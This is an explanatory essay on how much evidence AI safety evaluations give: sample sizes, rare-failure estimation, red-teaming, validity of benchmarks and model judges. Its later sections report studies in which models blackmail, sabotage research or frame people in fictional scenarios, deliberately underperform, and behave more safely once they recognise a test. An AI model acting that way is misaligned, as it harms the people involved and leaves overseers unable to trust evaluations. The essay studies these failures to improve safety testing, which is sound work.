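Repeating the scoring helps even less, because a scorer that misjudges an answer tends to misjudge it every time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times each and found that the ten ratings were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones. For the most consistent model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

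### Four prompts out of 328

Kaur uses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 to show how the unit of analysis changes a result. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts reserved for testing, and the scorer rated four responses as more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the failure rate is 1.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total. Users receive individual responses, so a claim about deployment needs the share of responses that were harmful, which the card does not give. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24 to 1.2 percent. According to the card, one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its responses, which suggests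 that responses to the same prompt were correlated. Depending on how strong that correlation was, the 1,640 responses provide as much evidence as 328 to 1,640 independent ones.

In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and no document that reported how strongly the results were correlated.

A test can give opposite impressions of a model's safety depending on how many responses are sampled per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74 percent had produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from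 0.3 percent to 17.9 percent. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but the low figure is closer to what someone who asks once will experience, while the high one matters more if an attacker can keep requesting new answers.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound shows which failure rates the test makes implausible. A decision-maker may have a more specific question, such as whether the model has an unacceptable failure rate or an acceptable one. Write p_u for the unacceptable rate and p_s for the acceptable one. With independent requests, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p_u)^n in one case and (1 − p_s)^n in the other. Dividing them gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

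Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

By Bayes' rule, the test result multiplies the odds that the model has the unacceptable rate by the ratio Λ. A ratio near 1 means that the result barely changed the odds, and a ratio near 0 means that it was strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one, because safety reports most often claim a 50 percent improvement. For example, Anthropic's announcement of Claude 2 said the model was "2x better" than its predecessor at giving harmless responses.

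Suppose the two rates are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent. A clean result on 520 requests has a probability of 0.594 at the higher rate and 0.771 at the lower, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 44 percent. Both rates are well below 0.57 percent, the upper limit from the rule of three, so the test was too short to rule out either. Even if the alternative were a model that never fails, the ratio would be 0.59, which leaves a 37 percent probability for the higher rate.

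The same 520 requests are much more informative if the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent. In that case, 138 clean results halve the odds of the higher rate, and 520 give a likelihood ratio of 0.073, which reduces a 50 percent probability of the higher rate to about 7 percent. For common kinds of failure, the arithmetic supports Kaur's view that benchmarks establish some claims.

Kaur also says, correctly, that a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure when the unacceptable failure rate is above roughly 0.13 percent. This is less striking than it sounds, because at higher rates a single failure also counts in the model's favour. A model that fails 1 percent of the time, for example, should produce about five failures in 520 requests, so a single failure suggests a lower rate. Only when the unacceptable rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent does a single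 failure count against the model and still provide weaker evidence than a clean result. For rarer harms, a single failure is far more informative than a clean result, and if other testers can reproduce it, it also shows that the model is capable of the harmful behaviour.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than setting a bound on one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With 520 prompts each, the chance is about 23 percent. A developer could therefore have good evidence that its new model rarely fails without having good evidence that it fails half as often as the old one.

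### How much evidence a release needs

A likelihood ratio does not determine whether the evidence is sufficient for a release. Kaur derives a threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds multiplied by Λ, so the developer should release the model only if Λ is no greater than the threshold τ (tau):

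τ = 1 / (L × prior odds)

A regulator might consider an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and begin with even odds that the model is unsafe. To justify release, a clean result then has to reduce those odds a hundredfold, to 0.01. That takes 915 independent requests if the unacceptable rate is 1 percent, and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent.

The prior odds matter as much as the costs. A developer that agrees with the regulator about the costs but puts the odds of an unsafe model at 1 to 100 gets a threshold of 1, so it would release the model without running the test. The developer and the regulator can agree on every number in the test report and still disagree about the release. Kaur proposes a reporting template in which developers state both L and the prior odds, so that outsiders can at least see where such a disagreement comes from.

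The table shows how many independent requests must all get harmless answers to support each claim. Each column uses a different unacceptable rate, with the acceptable rate set at half of it. The figures are Kaur's, and recalculating them from the formulas gives the same results.

| What the developer may claim after a clean result | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the unacceptable rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
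| A model with the unacceptable rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

After a clean test with any number of requests, a developer can state an upper bound on how often the harm occurs. If the prompts are independent, a clean run on AdvBench shows that the rate is probably below one in 174. That bound is too high to rule out a harm that occurs once in 10,000 requests.

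### Failures too rare for a benchmark

The numbers in each row grow about tenfold from one column to the next. For small rates, the required number of requests is approximately

n ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

so it rises in inverse proportion to the rate of the failure. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions to test Claude Sonnet 5.5 for misleading behaviour. If all of them had been independent and clean, the upper bound would have been about 0.07 percent.

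Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent tests. With that many tests, a clean result can halve the odds only if the unacceptable rate is above about 0.0014 percent, or one in 72,000. For lower rates, no benchmark within that limit is informative by this standard, however varied its prompts. A developer with cheap automated scoring could exceed the limit, but ten times as many tests would lower the threshold only tenfold, and writing a million unrelated requests is harder than generating a million similar ones.

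A catastrophic failure can be much rarer than one in 72,000 and still matter, because people use these models so much. Angell and colleagues point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer would give one a day on average if it received a million queries daily. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than that would take about three million clean tests. Nobody has good estimates of how often models help with chemical or biological weapons, so Kaur claims only that if a harm is this rare, the developer has to rely on other kinds of evidence.

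All of this applies to passive benchmarks, in which the developer fixes the prompts beforehand and counts the failures. A scorer that counts borderline answers as failures can help, because it makes the measured event more common. The developer can also change the sampling so that failures occur more often.

### Making rare failures common

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an established technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more readily. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. If the original was a thousand times less likely to give an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average over all the samples, with harmless answers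 counted as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often rarer failures occur. Their main example is a small model, Qwen3-8B, that they trained to compare secret passwords in a way that does not leak information through timing. Two thousand runs of the trained model typically produced no failures. Their method, ALE, measures how the safety training changed the probability of each next word, then reverses that change, going past the model as it was before the training until failures become common. In one batch of 1,024 runs of this exaggerated version, 124 failed. The researchers calculate how quickly the failure rate changes as the reversal gets weaker, and extrapolate back to the safety-trained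 model.

Extrapolating this far sounds risky, and the researchers say that their first, hand-drawn version of the line would normally count as reckless. So they checked ALE against direct measurements, some of which took hundreds of thousands of runs. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the measured rate. With around 1,000 labelled runs, the method worked for failure rates down to about one in 100,000. Importance sampling was more accurate for short code, which could fail in only one way. For longer code it was sometimes far off, because the unsafe version did not always reproduce every kind of failure.

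Kaur wrote that the limit would move if someone found a method whose required resources did not grow in proportion to the rarity of the harm. These two methods seem to qualify for some failures, but the evaluator has to know which failure to look for, have access to the model's internal probabilities, and be able to make the failure common. Both methods estimate how often a model fails on given prompts, so they cannot find an unusual prompt that nobody thought to include. They make it feasible to measure a known, rare failure, but a claim that a model has no catastrophic failures also covers unknown ones.

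In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the variation between prompts. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer, which is often small but above zero even when the model appears to refuse. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method works only if the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use, and attackers have good reason to send different kinds of prompts.

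A fourth method guarantees a minimum for the probability that a model answers a prompt harmfully, but a developer that wants to show its model is safe needs a maximum. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search through the possible answers to a prompt, steering towards harmful ones, and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The true probability of harm is at least this total, but it could be much higher because the search covers only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. A low total therefore doesn't show that harmful answers are unlikely.

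### Expert red teaming

Skilled attackers also make failures more common, by adapting to the model's responses instead of working through a fixed list. Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to cover them. Let q1 be the probability that a red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q0 the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

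Λ = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

Suppose a red team would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Two failed campaigns divide the odds by 81. For a harm with an unacceptable rate of 0.1 percent, a passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to match one failed campaign. These success rates are illustrative, as Kaur has no measurements for real red teams.

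A failed red-teaming campaign can be weak evidence of safety even if the team usually succeeds against unsafe models. Some red teams can get almost any model to say something that the scorer counts as harmful, such as information found in a school textbook. If such a team succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of safe ones, a failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third. Five failed campaigns in a row reduce them about 7.6-fold, slightly less than one failed campaign by the more discriminating team. (A caption in Kaur's paper gives the difference in evidence between these two cases as two orders of magnitude, but the figures in the table are nearly equal.) Red-teaming reports often give an attack success rate, but that rate alone is not enough to work out how much evidence a failed attack provides.

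Each trial in the formula is a whole campaign, so an evaluator who counts individual messages will greatly exaggerate the evidence. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. If the expert started with a mistaken idea about the model's weaknesses, all 100 messages may fail for the same reason. An independent trial needs a different person who starts again without any information from the first. Passive tests have a similar problem if the model detects that it is being tested, because that alone might explain all 520 refusals.

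Estimating q1 requires positive controls, which here are models that the evaluators know to be unsafe, and the estimate is imprecise when there are few of them. If a red team succeeds against nine out of ten such models, the estimate is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to nearly 100 percent. If q1 is only 56 percent and q0 is still 10 percent, a failed campaign only about halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

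Estimating q0 is even harder because it requires models that the evaluators have good reason to think are safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit when no estimate is available, which is the cautious choice. If q1 really is 90 percent and the evaluators can justify only an upper limit of 50 percent for q0, one failed campaign reduces the odds at least fivefold.

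## Whether the test measures what the claim is about

A developer could run a million independent tests without a failure and still make a false safety claim, because that result puts an upper limit only on how often one scorer would mark answers to one kind of prompt as harmful. A claim about how safe the model is in use requires two more inferences. The first is from the score to a property of the model, such as a tendency to avoid harm. This inference depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The second is from test conditions to real use, and its soundness is called external validity.

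A test can measure the intended property without representing real conditions, or the reverse. A hacking exercise might measure hacking skill accurately, but only on software that nobody uses any more. A set of real user requests might closely represent how people use the model, but the scorer might reward polite wording instead of harmlessness.

### From anxiety tests to harmlessness

Psychologists worked on the first step decades before anyone tested a language model. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained construct validity, an idea they had developed with other members of an American Psychological Association committee while drawing up standards for new tests. An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks can check it later by seeing whether the high scorers do the job well. Construct validity becomes important when no such outcome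 fully defines the property being tested, as with anxiety or a model's harmlessness.

In their invented example, students' scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but not to justify saying that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Suppose the scores also correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with friends' ratings of the students' tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety then explains the results better than ambition does, although no single correlation would have been enough to show this.

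Cronbach and Meehl also warn that the standard of comparison may be no better than the test. A psychiatrist might rate a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and a crude dot-counting test could be just as informative. AI developers risk the same mistake when they check a new benchmark against an older one that nobody has validated.

In *Validity*, Messick (1987) argued that construct validity is the only type of validity and that it requires many lines of evidence. Messick's later *Validity of Psychological Assessment* extends construct validity to the social consequences of using test scores. On this view, a refusal score might be valid for choosing between two drafts of a model but not for deciding whether to release one.

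### Kane's validity argument

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, turned this view into a procedure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies his approach to machine learning, explains that Kane treats validity as a property of an interpretation or use of a score, not of the test itself. The tester first sets out every inference, or support claim, between the score and the conclusion, then evaluates whether the evidence supports them.

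Kane distinguishes four of them, which can be illustrated with the 520 harmful requests:

- **Scoring:** the marks correctly reflect whether each answer was harmful.
- **Generalisation:** the model would do about as well on other requests of the same kind.
- **Extrapolation:** it would also refuse real poisoners, who write different requests.
- **Decision:** this result is good enough to justify release.

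Sample size mostly helps with generalisation. A larger test does little for the other three.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, applied the four inferences to its own scale of model capability. Scoring failed because, on six of the nine testable anchors, models from different years performed differently even when the scale rated them as equally capable. Generalisation was not established. Extrapolation passed because estimated capability rose with release date across 757 models and followed two outside measures. A scale can evidently track broad progress even when some of its components are faulty. This may be tolerable in a price index but less so in a safety claim, which usually concerns one model and one ability.

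Evidence for each inference is still not enough if the inferences do not connect. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, quotes Kane's remark that a chain of reasoning "is only as strong as its weakest link", and adds that somebody first has to show that the links form a chain. In Reynolds's notation, Warr(C) means that inference C has enough support for its intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making the first inference and then the second:

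Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

For example, one study might show that a language model answers legal questions well, and another might show that lawyers catch the errors in memos from a research product. Both studies are about "legal work", but the second may involve a different system, different tasks and different people, in which case the first doesn't support its findings. Reynolds recommends writing down what each study examined, along with its population, conditions, outcome and timing, and comparing them. An AI developer who does this might find that "the model" meant a version without safety training in one test and a product with filters in the next.

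Reynolds also borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman about observations that fit several incompatible generalisations. The 520 refusals fit "this model refuses harmful requests" and "this model refuses requests that look like a benchmark" equally well. More requests of the same kind cannot distinguish between the two, so the developer needs requests that the model would refuse under one description but not the other.

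### How AI benchmarks measure up

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4 percent of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. About 78 percent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, often in alignment benchmarks because they target properties such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2 percent of the articles compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

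Taking questions from a convenient source can make a test misleading. Some mathematics benchmarks, for example, reuse problems from exams that forbid calculators, so the numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

Bean and colleagues examined what benchmark designers wrote, while *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined how benchmarks rank models. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and dropped eight benchmarks that had stopped separating the models or had formatting problems. They applied Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning about the anxiety test to models instead of students: benchmarks that measure the same property should rank the models in a similar order, and benchmarks that measure different properties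 should agree less.

Safety benchmarks with the same label were often only weakly correlated. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two benchmarks of the same kind was frequently near or below zero, so a model that ranked high on one bias benchmark could easily rank low on another. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with tests of general ability than with one another.

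Scores on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, can reflect a model's reasoning ability as well as its bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and its accuracy score is the same either way. Across the models, BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report no other bias result for a new commercial model, so readers may mistake an improvement in reasoning for a reduction in bias.

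Weak agreement does not prove that the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that "bias" may cover several unrelated properties, each of which a benchmark could measure well. Their method also does not remove the influence of general ability, which may raise scores on many tests. But a developer that reports one refusal benchmark cannot assume that another would have given the same impression. The method can also support a benchmark, as it did for OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. OR-Bench agreed much better with other tests of excessive refusal than with tests of ability.

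### From an attacker to a score and back

Tests of dangerous abilities rely on a series of substitutes for the real threat. In their cyber template, Goemans and colleagues start with the threat of a novice attacking infrastructure and identify the critical steps, which are finding and exploiting a weakness. Hacking exercises stand in for those steps, and the model's score on the exercises is then used to support a claim about real attackers.

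Each link can fail in two directions. Some of the failures in the table come from Goemans and colleagues, and the others are illustrations.

| Link | What must hold | How a dangerous model can look safe | How a harmless model can look dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to critical steps | The attack requires these steps | Attackers use a method that governments have kept secret | Attackers can already do these steps without help |
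| Critical steps to proxy task | A model that can help with a step can also do the exercise | The model is a good tutor but cannot finish an exercise alone | The model has memorised published solutions |
| Proxy task to score | The score reflects the model's full ability | Evaluators prompt the model badly, or it underperforms on purpose | The scorer accepts a lucky guess |
| Score to claim about attackers | The threshold marks the point where help becomes significant | Attackers have better tools or data than the evaluators | Real attackers lack the patience to use the help |

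An inability claim requires that any model able to give serious help would score above the threshold, but models that couldn't give serious help may score above it too. A developer can therefore make the claim safer by choosing easy exercises and a low threshold, though this produces more false alarms. The approach works only if the exercises are easier than a real attack in every respect that matters. An exercise may be technically simpler than a real attack but require the model to work alone for hours, whereas a real attacker would correct the model's mistakes along the way.

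For the same reason, the test has to include the ways an attacker might use the model. Goemans and colleagues distinguish experiments in which people work with a chatbot from automated tests in which the model acts as an agent and uses software tools to carry out a task. A skilled attacker could build an agent that outperforms a person using the chatbot, so a reassuring result in one set-up does not show that the model is safe in the other.

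The threshold can mislead even if evaluators base it on how well people do unaided. Paid volunteers may not try as hard as criminals, and separate scores for finding and exploiting weaknesses may not show what a model can do when it combines the two. Trials that compare a proxy with real outcomes can test some of these assumptions directly.

### From test prompts to real prompts

External validity can be expressed mathematically. Let Q be the distribution of prompts in the test and P the distribution in real use. Let h(x) equal 1 if the model answers prompt x harmfully and 0 otherwise. A clean test puts an upper bound on E_Q[h], the harm rate on test prompts, but the safety claim is about E_P[h], the harm rate in use.

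Kaur shows that the first rate places no limit on the second without a further assumption. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to every prompt in some set A and to no others. Then:

E_Q[h] = Q(A)

E_P[h] = P(A)

Q(A) can be almost zero while P(A) is almost one. For example, prompts in A, which the model answers harmfully, might make up one in 10,000 test prompts and 90 percent of real ones. The model would then have about a 95 percent chance of passing a 520-prompt test. A longer test would estimate Q(A) more precisely but provide no information about P(A).

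The developer needs a linking assumption that connects the two distributions. A simple one is that no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in real use as in the test:

P(A) ≤ c × Q(A) for every set A

Therefore, E_P[h] ≤ c × E_Q[h]. If c is 10, the upper bound of 0.57 percent from 520 clean answers becomes 5.7 percent. If real users send any kind of prompt that the test leaves out, no finite c satisfies the assumption. Attackers make the assumption especially hard to defend because they discard prompts that fail and reuse those that succeed, which moves real use towards A.

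Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found a gap between the benchmark prompts and the queries. The gap was about the same whether Kaur measured similarity by shared words or with a neural network that represents meaning. Part of it would appear whenever a narrow set of prompts is compared with a varied one. More surprisingly, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so passing both does not show that a model is safe on prompts that fall between them.

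The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur thinks building a public collection of attack traffic is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

An agent's own choices affect which situations a test covers. If an agent never opens an e-mail containing a temptation, its response to that temptation remains untested. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* recommends recording such cases as "not evaluated" instead of counting them as passes. In its simulation, 17 of 72 combinations of component and operating conditions had too little data for a judgement. Counting these as passes would have made the results look better without evidence.

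### Training on the test

A test can also stop measuring a property when the developer has trained the model on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. The main test put the model in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22 percent of cases.

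The researchers generated thousands of similar situations and trained the model on examples in which an AI resisted the temptation. The rate of misbehaviour in the test fell only to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3 percent, and with more data, to about 1 percent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits that covered other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

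Training a model on cases similar to the test can weaken its score as evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 percent of sound models pass the test but only 10 percent of models with a broad tendency to misbehave do. The likelihood ratio is then 9.5, so a pass divides the odds that a model has this tendency by 9.5. If training on similar cases lets 90 percent of the faulty models pass, a pass reduces those odds by only about 5 percent. The low score is still accurate, since the model does behave better in those situations, but it is nearly useless as evidence about other situations.

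Kutasov and colleagues also tried training data that was much less like the test, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas. Training on it worked as well on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model did better on the audits. A good test score is therefore stronger evidence when the training had little in common with the test. How the developer chose the training data also matters, because trying many datasets and keeping the one with the best test score is a milder way of fitting the model to the test. The separate audits are valuable for this reason, as long as the developer does not start fitting the model to them too.

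### The scorer as part of the instrument

Many tests use a language model to judge whether each answer is acceptable. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1 percent of benchmarks used such a judge for at least some of their scoring. The judge is part of the test, so its mistakes affect what the score means.

Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found signs that agreement between two benchmarks scored by a model judge may come partly from how they were scored. Whether two benchmarks both used a model judge predicted how similarly they ranked the models. Once the analysis accounted for this, benchmarks on the same subject no longer ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks on different subjects. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the open-ended tasks that require one.

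Developers usually defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. That figure can mislead when failures are rare. If 1 percent of answers are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with a perfect human reviewer 99 percent of the time. The developer should report how many of the known harmful answers the judge catches.

People are also an imperfect standard. In the aviation study described earlier, one reviewer judged none of the outputs unsafe, while another judged 35 percent unsafe. Even the experts recruited by Bean and colleagues agreed only moderately when two of them classified the same paper, scoring 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

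A harder problem arises when the judge and the tested model make the same mistakes. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that using one language model to confirm another's output is circular, because the second model adds an opinion but no new observation, and that a more capable judge would not fix this. The paper also cites research showing that model judges favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own answers.

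This seems right for a judge that nobody has checked, but too strong as a general rule. When people label a sample of answers and measure the judge's errors, they add evidence that doesn't come from a model. The judge can then serve as an instrument with a known error rate. That rate applies only to answers like those in the sample, so the sample should include answers from the model under test.

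Anthropic's experiments may be an example of shared error. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting their training examples with a preference model, an automated scorer that Anthropic used in training Claude. The scorer worked less well than a language model with explicit instructions about what to look for. The researchers think that the scorer, like Claude at the time, was poor at distinguishing appropriate behaviour in these situations. If so, it would have been least reliable where Claude was most likely to misbehave.

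### Questionnaires and agents

Some safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. One gives a babysitter two options, keeping the child safe or exposing the child to something lethal, and a model that picks the first has only described good behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that such answers are poor evidence of what the same model would do as an agent. This objection applies less to refusal tests when the text itself is dangerous, because a model that writes out instructions for making a poison has done the harmful thing.

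The argument rests on four differences between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent. First, the model learns about its situation differently. In a questionnaire, it is told plainly that it is about to be replaced and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent might find the same news in one e-mail among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a list of files, and nobody would point out that it raised an ethical question. Second, the agent can take many actions that the questionnaire never listed. Third, it sees the results of each action and adjusts. Fourth, its software gives it memory and prompts it to plan. A questionnaire is informative about agents only if the model behaves much the same despite all four differences.

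Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. They also cite an experiment in which standard safety training corrected a misaligned model's behaviour in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They call their evidence preliminary and the general question open. Small changes in the input can also matter. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the fictional scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

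Questionnaires are easy to run and score, and they suit some risks that arise only in chat. The best argument for using them to test agents is that a model's answers and actions may have a common cause. The advice experiment partly supports this, because training the model only to advise people in conversation made it behave better as an agent. But the experiment did not show that questionnaire answers predict which models will act badly. Kutasov and colleagues also attribute the original misbehaviour largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, which suggests that good conduct in chat had not carried over to acting as an agent by itself.

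Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose that defenders test the prediction by giving the questionnaire to models trained to misbehave and checking whether it identifies them. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same method in psychology, where researchers checked a scale of attitudes to the church by comparing churchgoers with people who stayed away. Finding no difference would have cast serious doubt on the scale. For AI, researchers would need many kinds of misbehaving model, acting as agents in varied situations. Even then, a questionnaire that identifies models trained to misbehave openly might miss one that recognises the test and gives the answer its developer wants.

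## What a failure to find something proves

Developers often have to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability or a bad motive on the grounds that evaluators looked for it and did not find it. This argument is sound if the search would probably have found the thing had it been there. Someone who looks into a well-lit garage and sees no car has excellent evidence that there is no car, but very little evidence that there is no mouse, because a mouse is easy to miss.

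The reasoning about failed red-team campaigns applies to any search for an ability in a model. If a search has probability d of finding an ability the model has, and never reports one the model lacks, then one failure multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1 − d.

Repeating the search helps only if the repetitions could fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a probability w that, if the model has the ability, something defeats every search the evaluators know how to run. Otherwise, each search succeeds with probability d. The likelihood ratio of n failed searches is then

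Λ = w + (1 − w)(1 − d)^n

With d at 90 percent and w at zero, three failed searches reduce the odds that the ability is present a thousandfold. With w at 10 percent, they reduce the odds only about tenfold, and three hundred more searches would make almost no difference. A developer who wants to show that an ability is absent therefore needs evidence that w is small, which more tests of the same kind cannot provide. The main worries are that the testers did not know how to elicit the ability, or that the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

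### Abilities that testers did not bring out

An elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better prompts, tools or training, or more computing power. Evaluators usually cannot measure the whole gap, because they do not know the model's full ability. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability in a model and checking which methods recover it.

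*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reviews two such experiments. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the full ability. In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues recovered hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions by prompting alone, but for one of their models, only further training worked on a programming task. An evaluator who used only prompts would have wrongly reported that this model could not do the task. The results are encouraging for developers who use further training, but the researchers had hidden these abilities themselves, and an ability that stays hidden for some other reason might be harder to recover.

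Evaluators can also miss an ability by stopping too soon. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). If its true success rate was 30 percent, evaluators who stopped after three attempts would have had a 34 percent chance of seeing no success. Some older models got only about five attempts at the full token limit, and a model with the same 30 percent success rate would fail all five about 17 percent of the time.

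### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a dangerous model look safe even if the testers do everything else well. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 open models 313 harmful requests, combined with a known technique for getting past refusals. In one condition, the prompt did not mention an evaluation. In another, the prompt presented the task as a formal evaluation and described its subject, scoring and possible consequences. A separate language model read each tested model's written reasoning and judged whether the tested model had recognised the test. The table shows results for five of the models.

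| Model | Safe answers, not told | Recognised test, not told | Safe answers, told | Recognised test, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 9% | 12% | 40% | 43% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 0% | 78% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 3% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 6% | 34% | 80% |

The right-hand columns show how much a safety score can depend on what the model takes its situation to be. Given the same requests, Mistral Large went from almost never answering safely to doing so in about four cases out of five once the test was announced. A developer who saw only the second score would have greatly overestimated how safely the model responds to someone who isn't testing it. Real evaluators would not announce the test like this, so these results do not measure how often models recognize ordinary evaluations.

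A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. In another condition, Fan and colleagues encouraged the models to consider whether they were being assessed and showed them records of their recent test answers. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the evaluation in 92 percent of cases, yet only 7 percent of its answers were safe. A high rate of evaluation awareness is therefore a reason to doubt a clean result, but it does not measure how wrong that result is.

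The change in behaviour also need not be deliberate. A model trained on text about students and job applicants may have picked up the habit of behaving well when tested. Either way, its good behaviour during tests gives the developer poor evidence of how it will behave in other situations.

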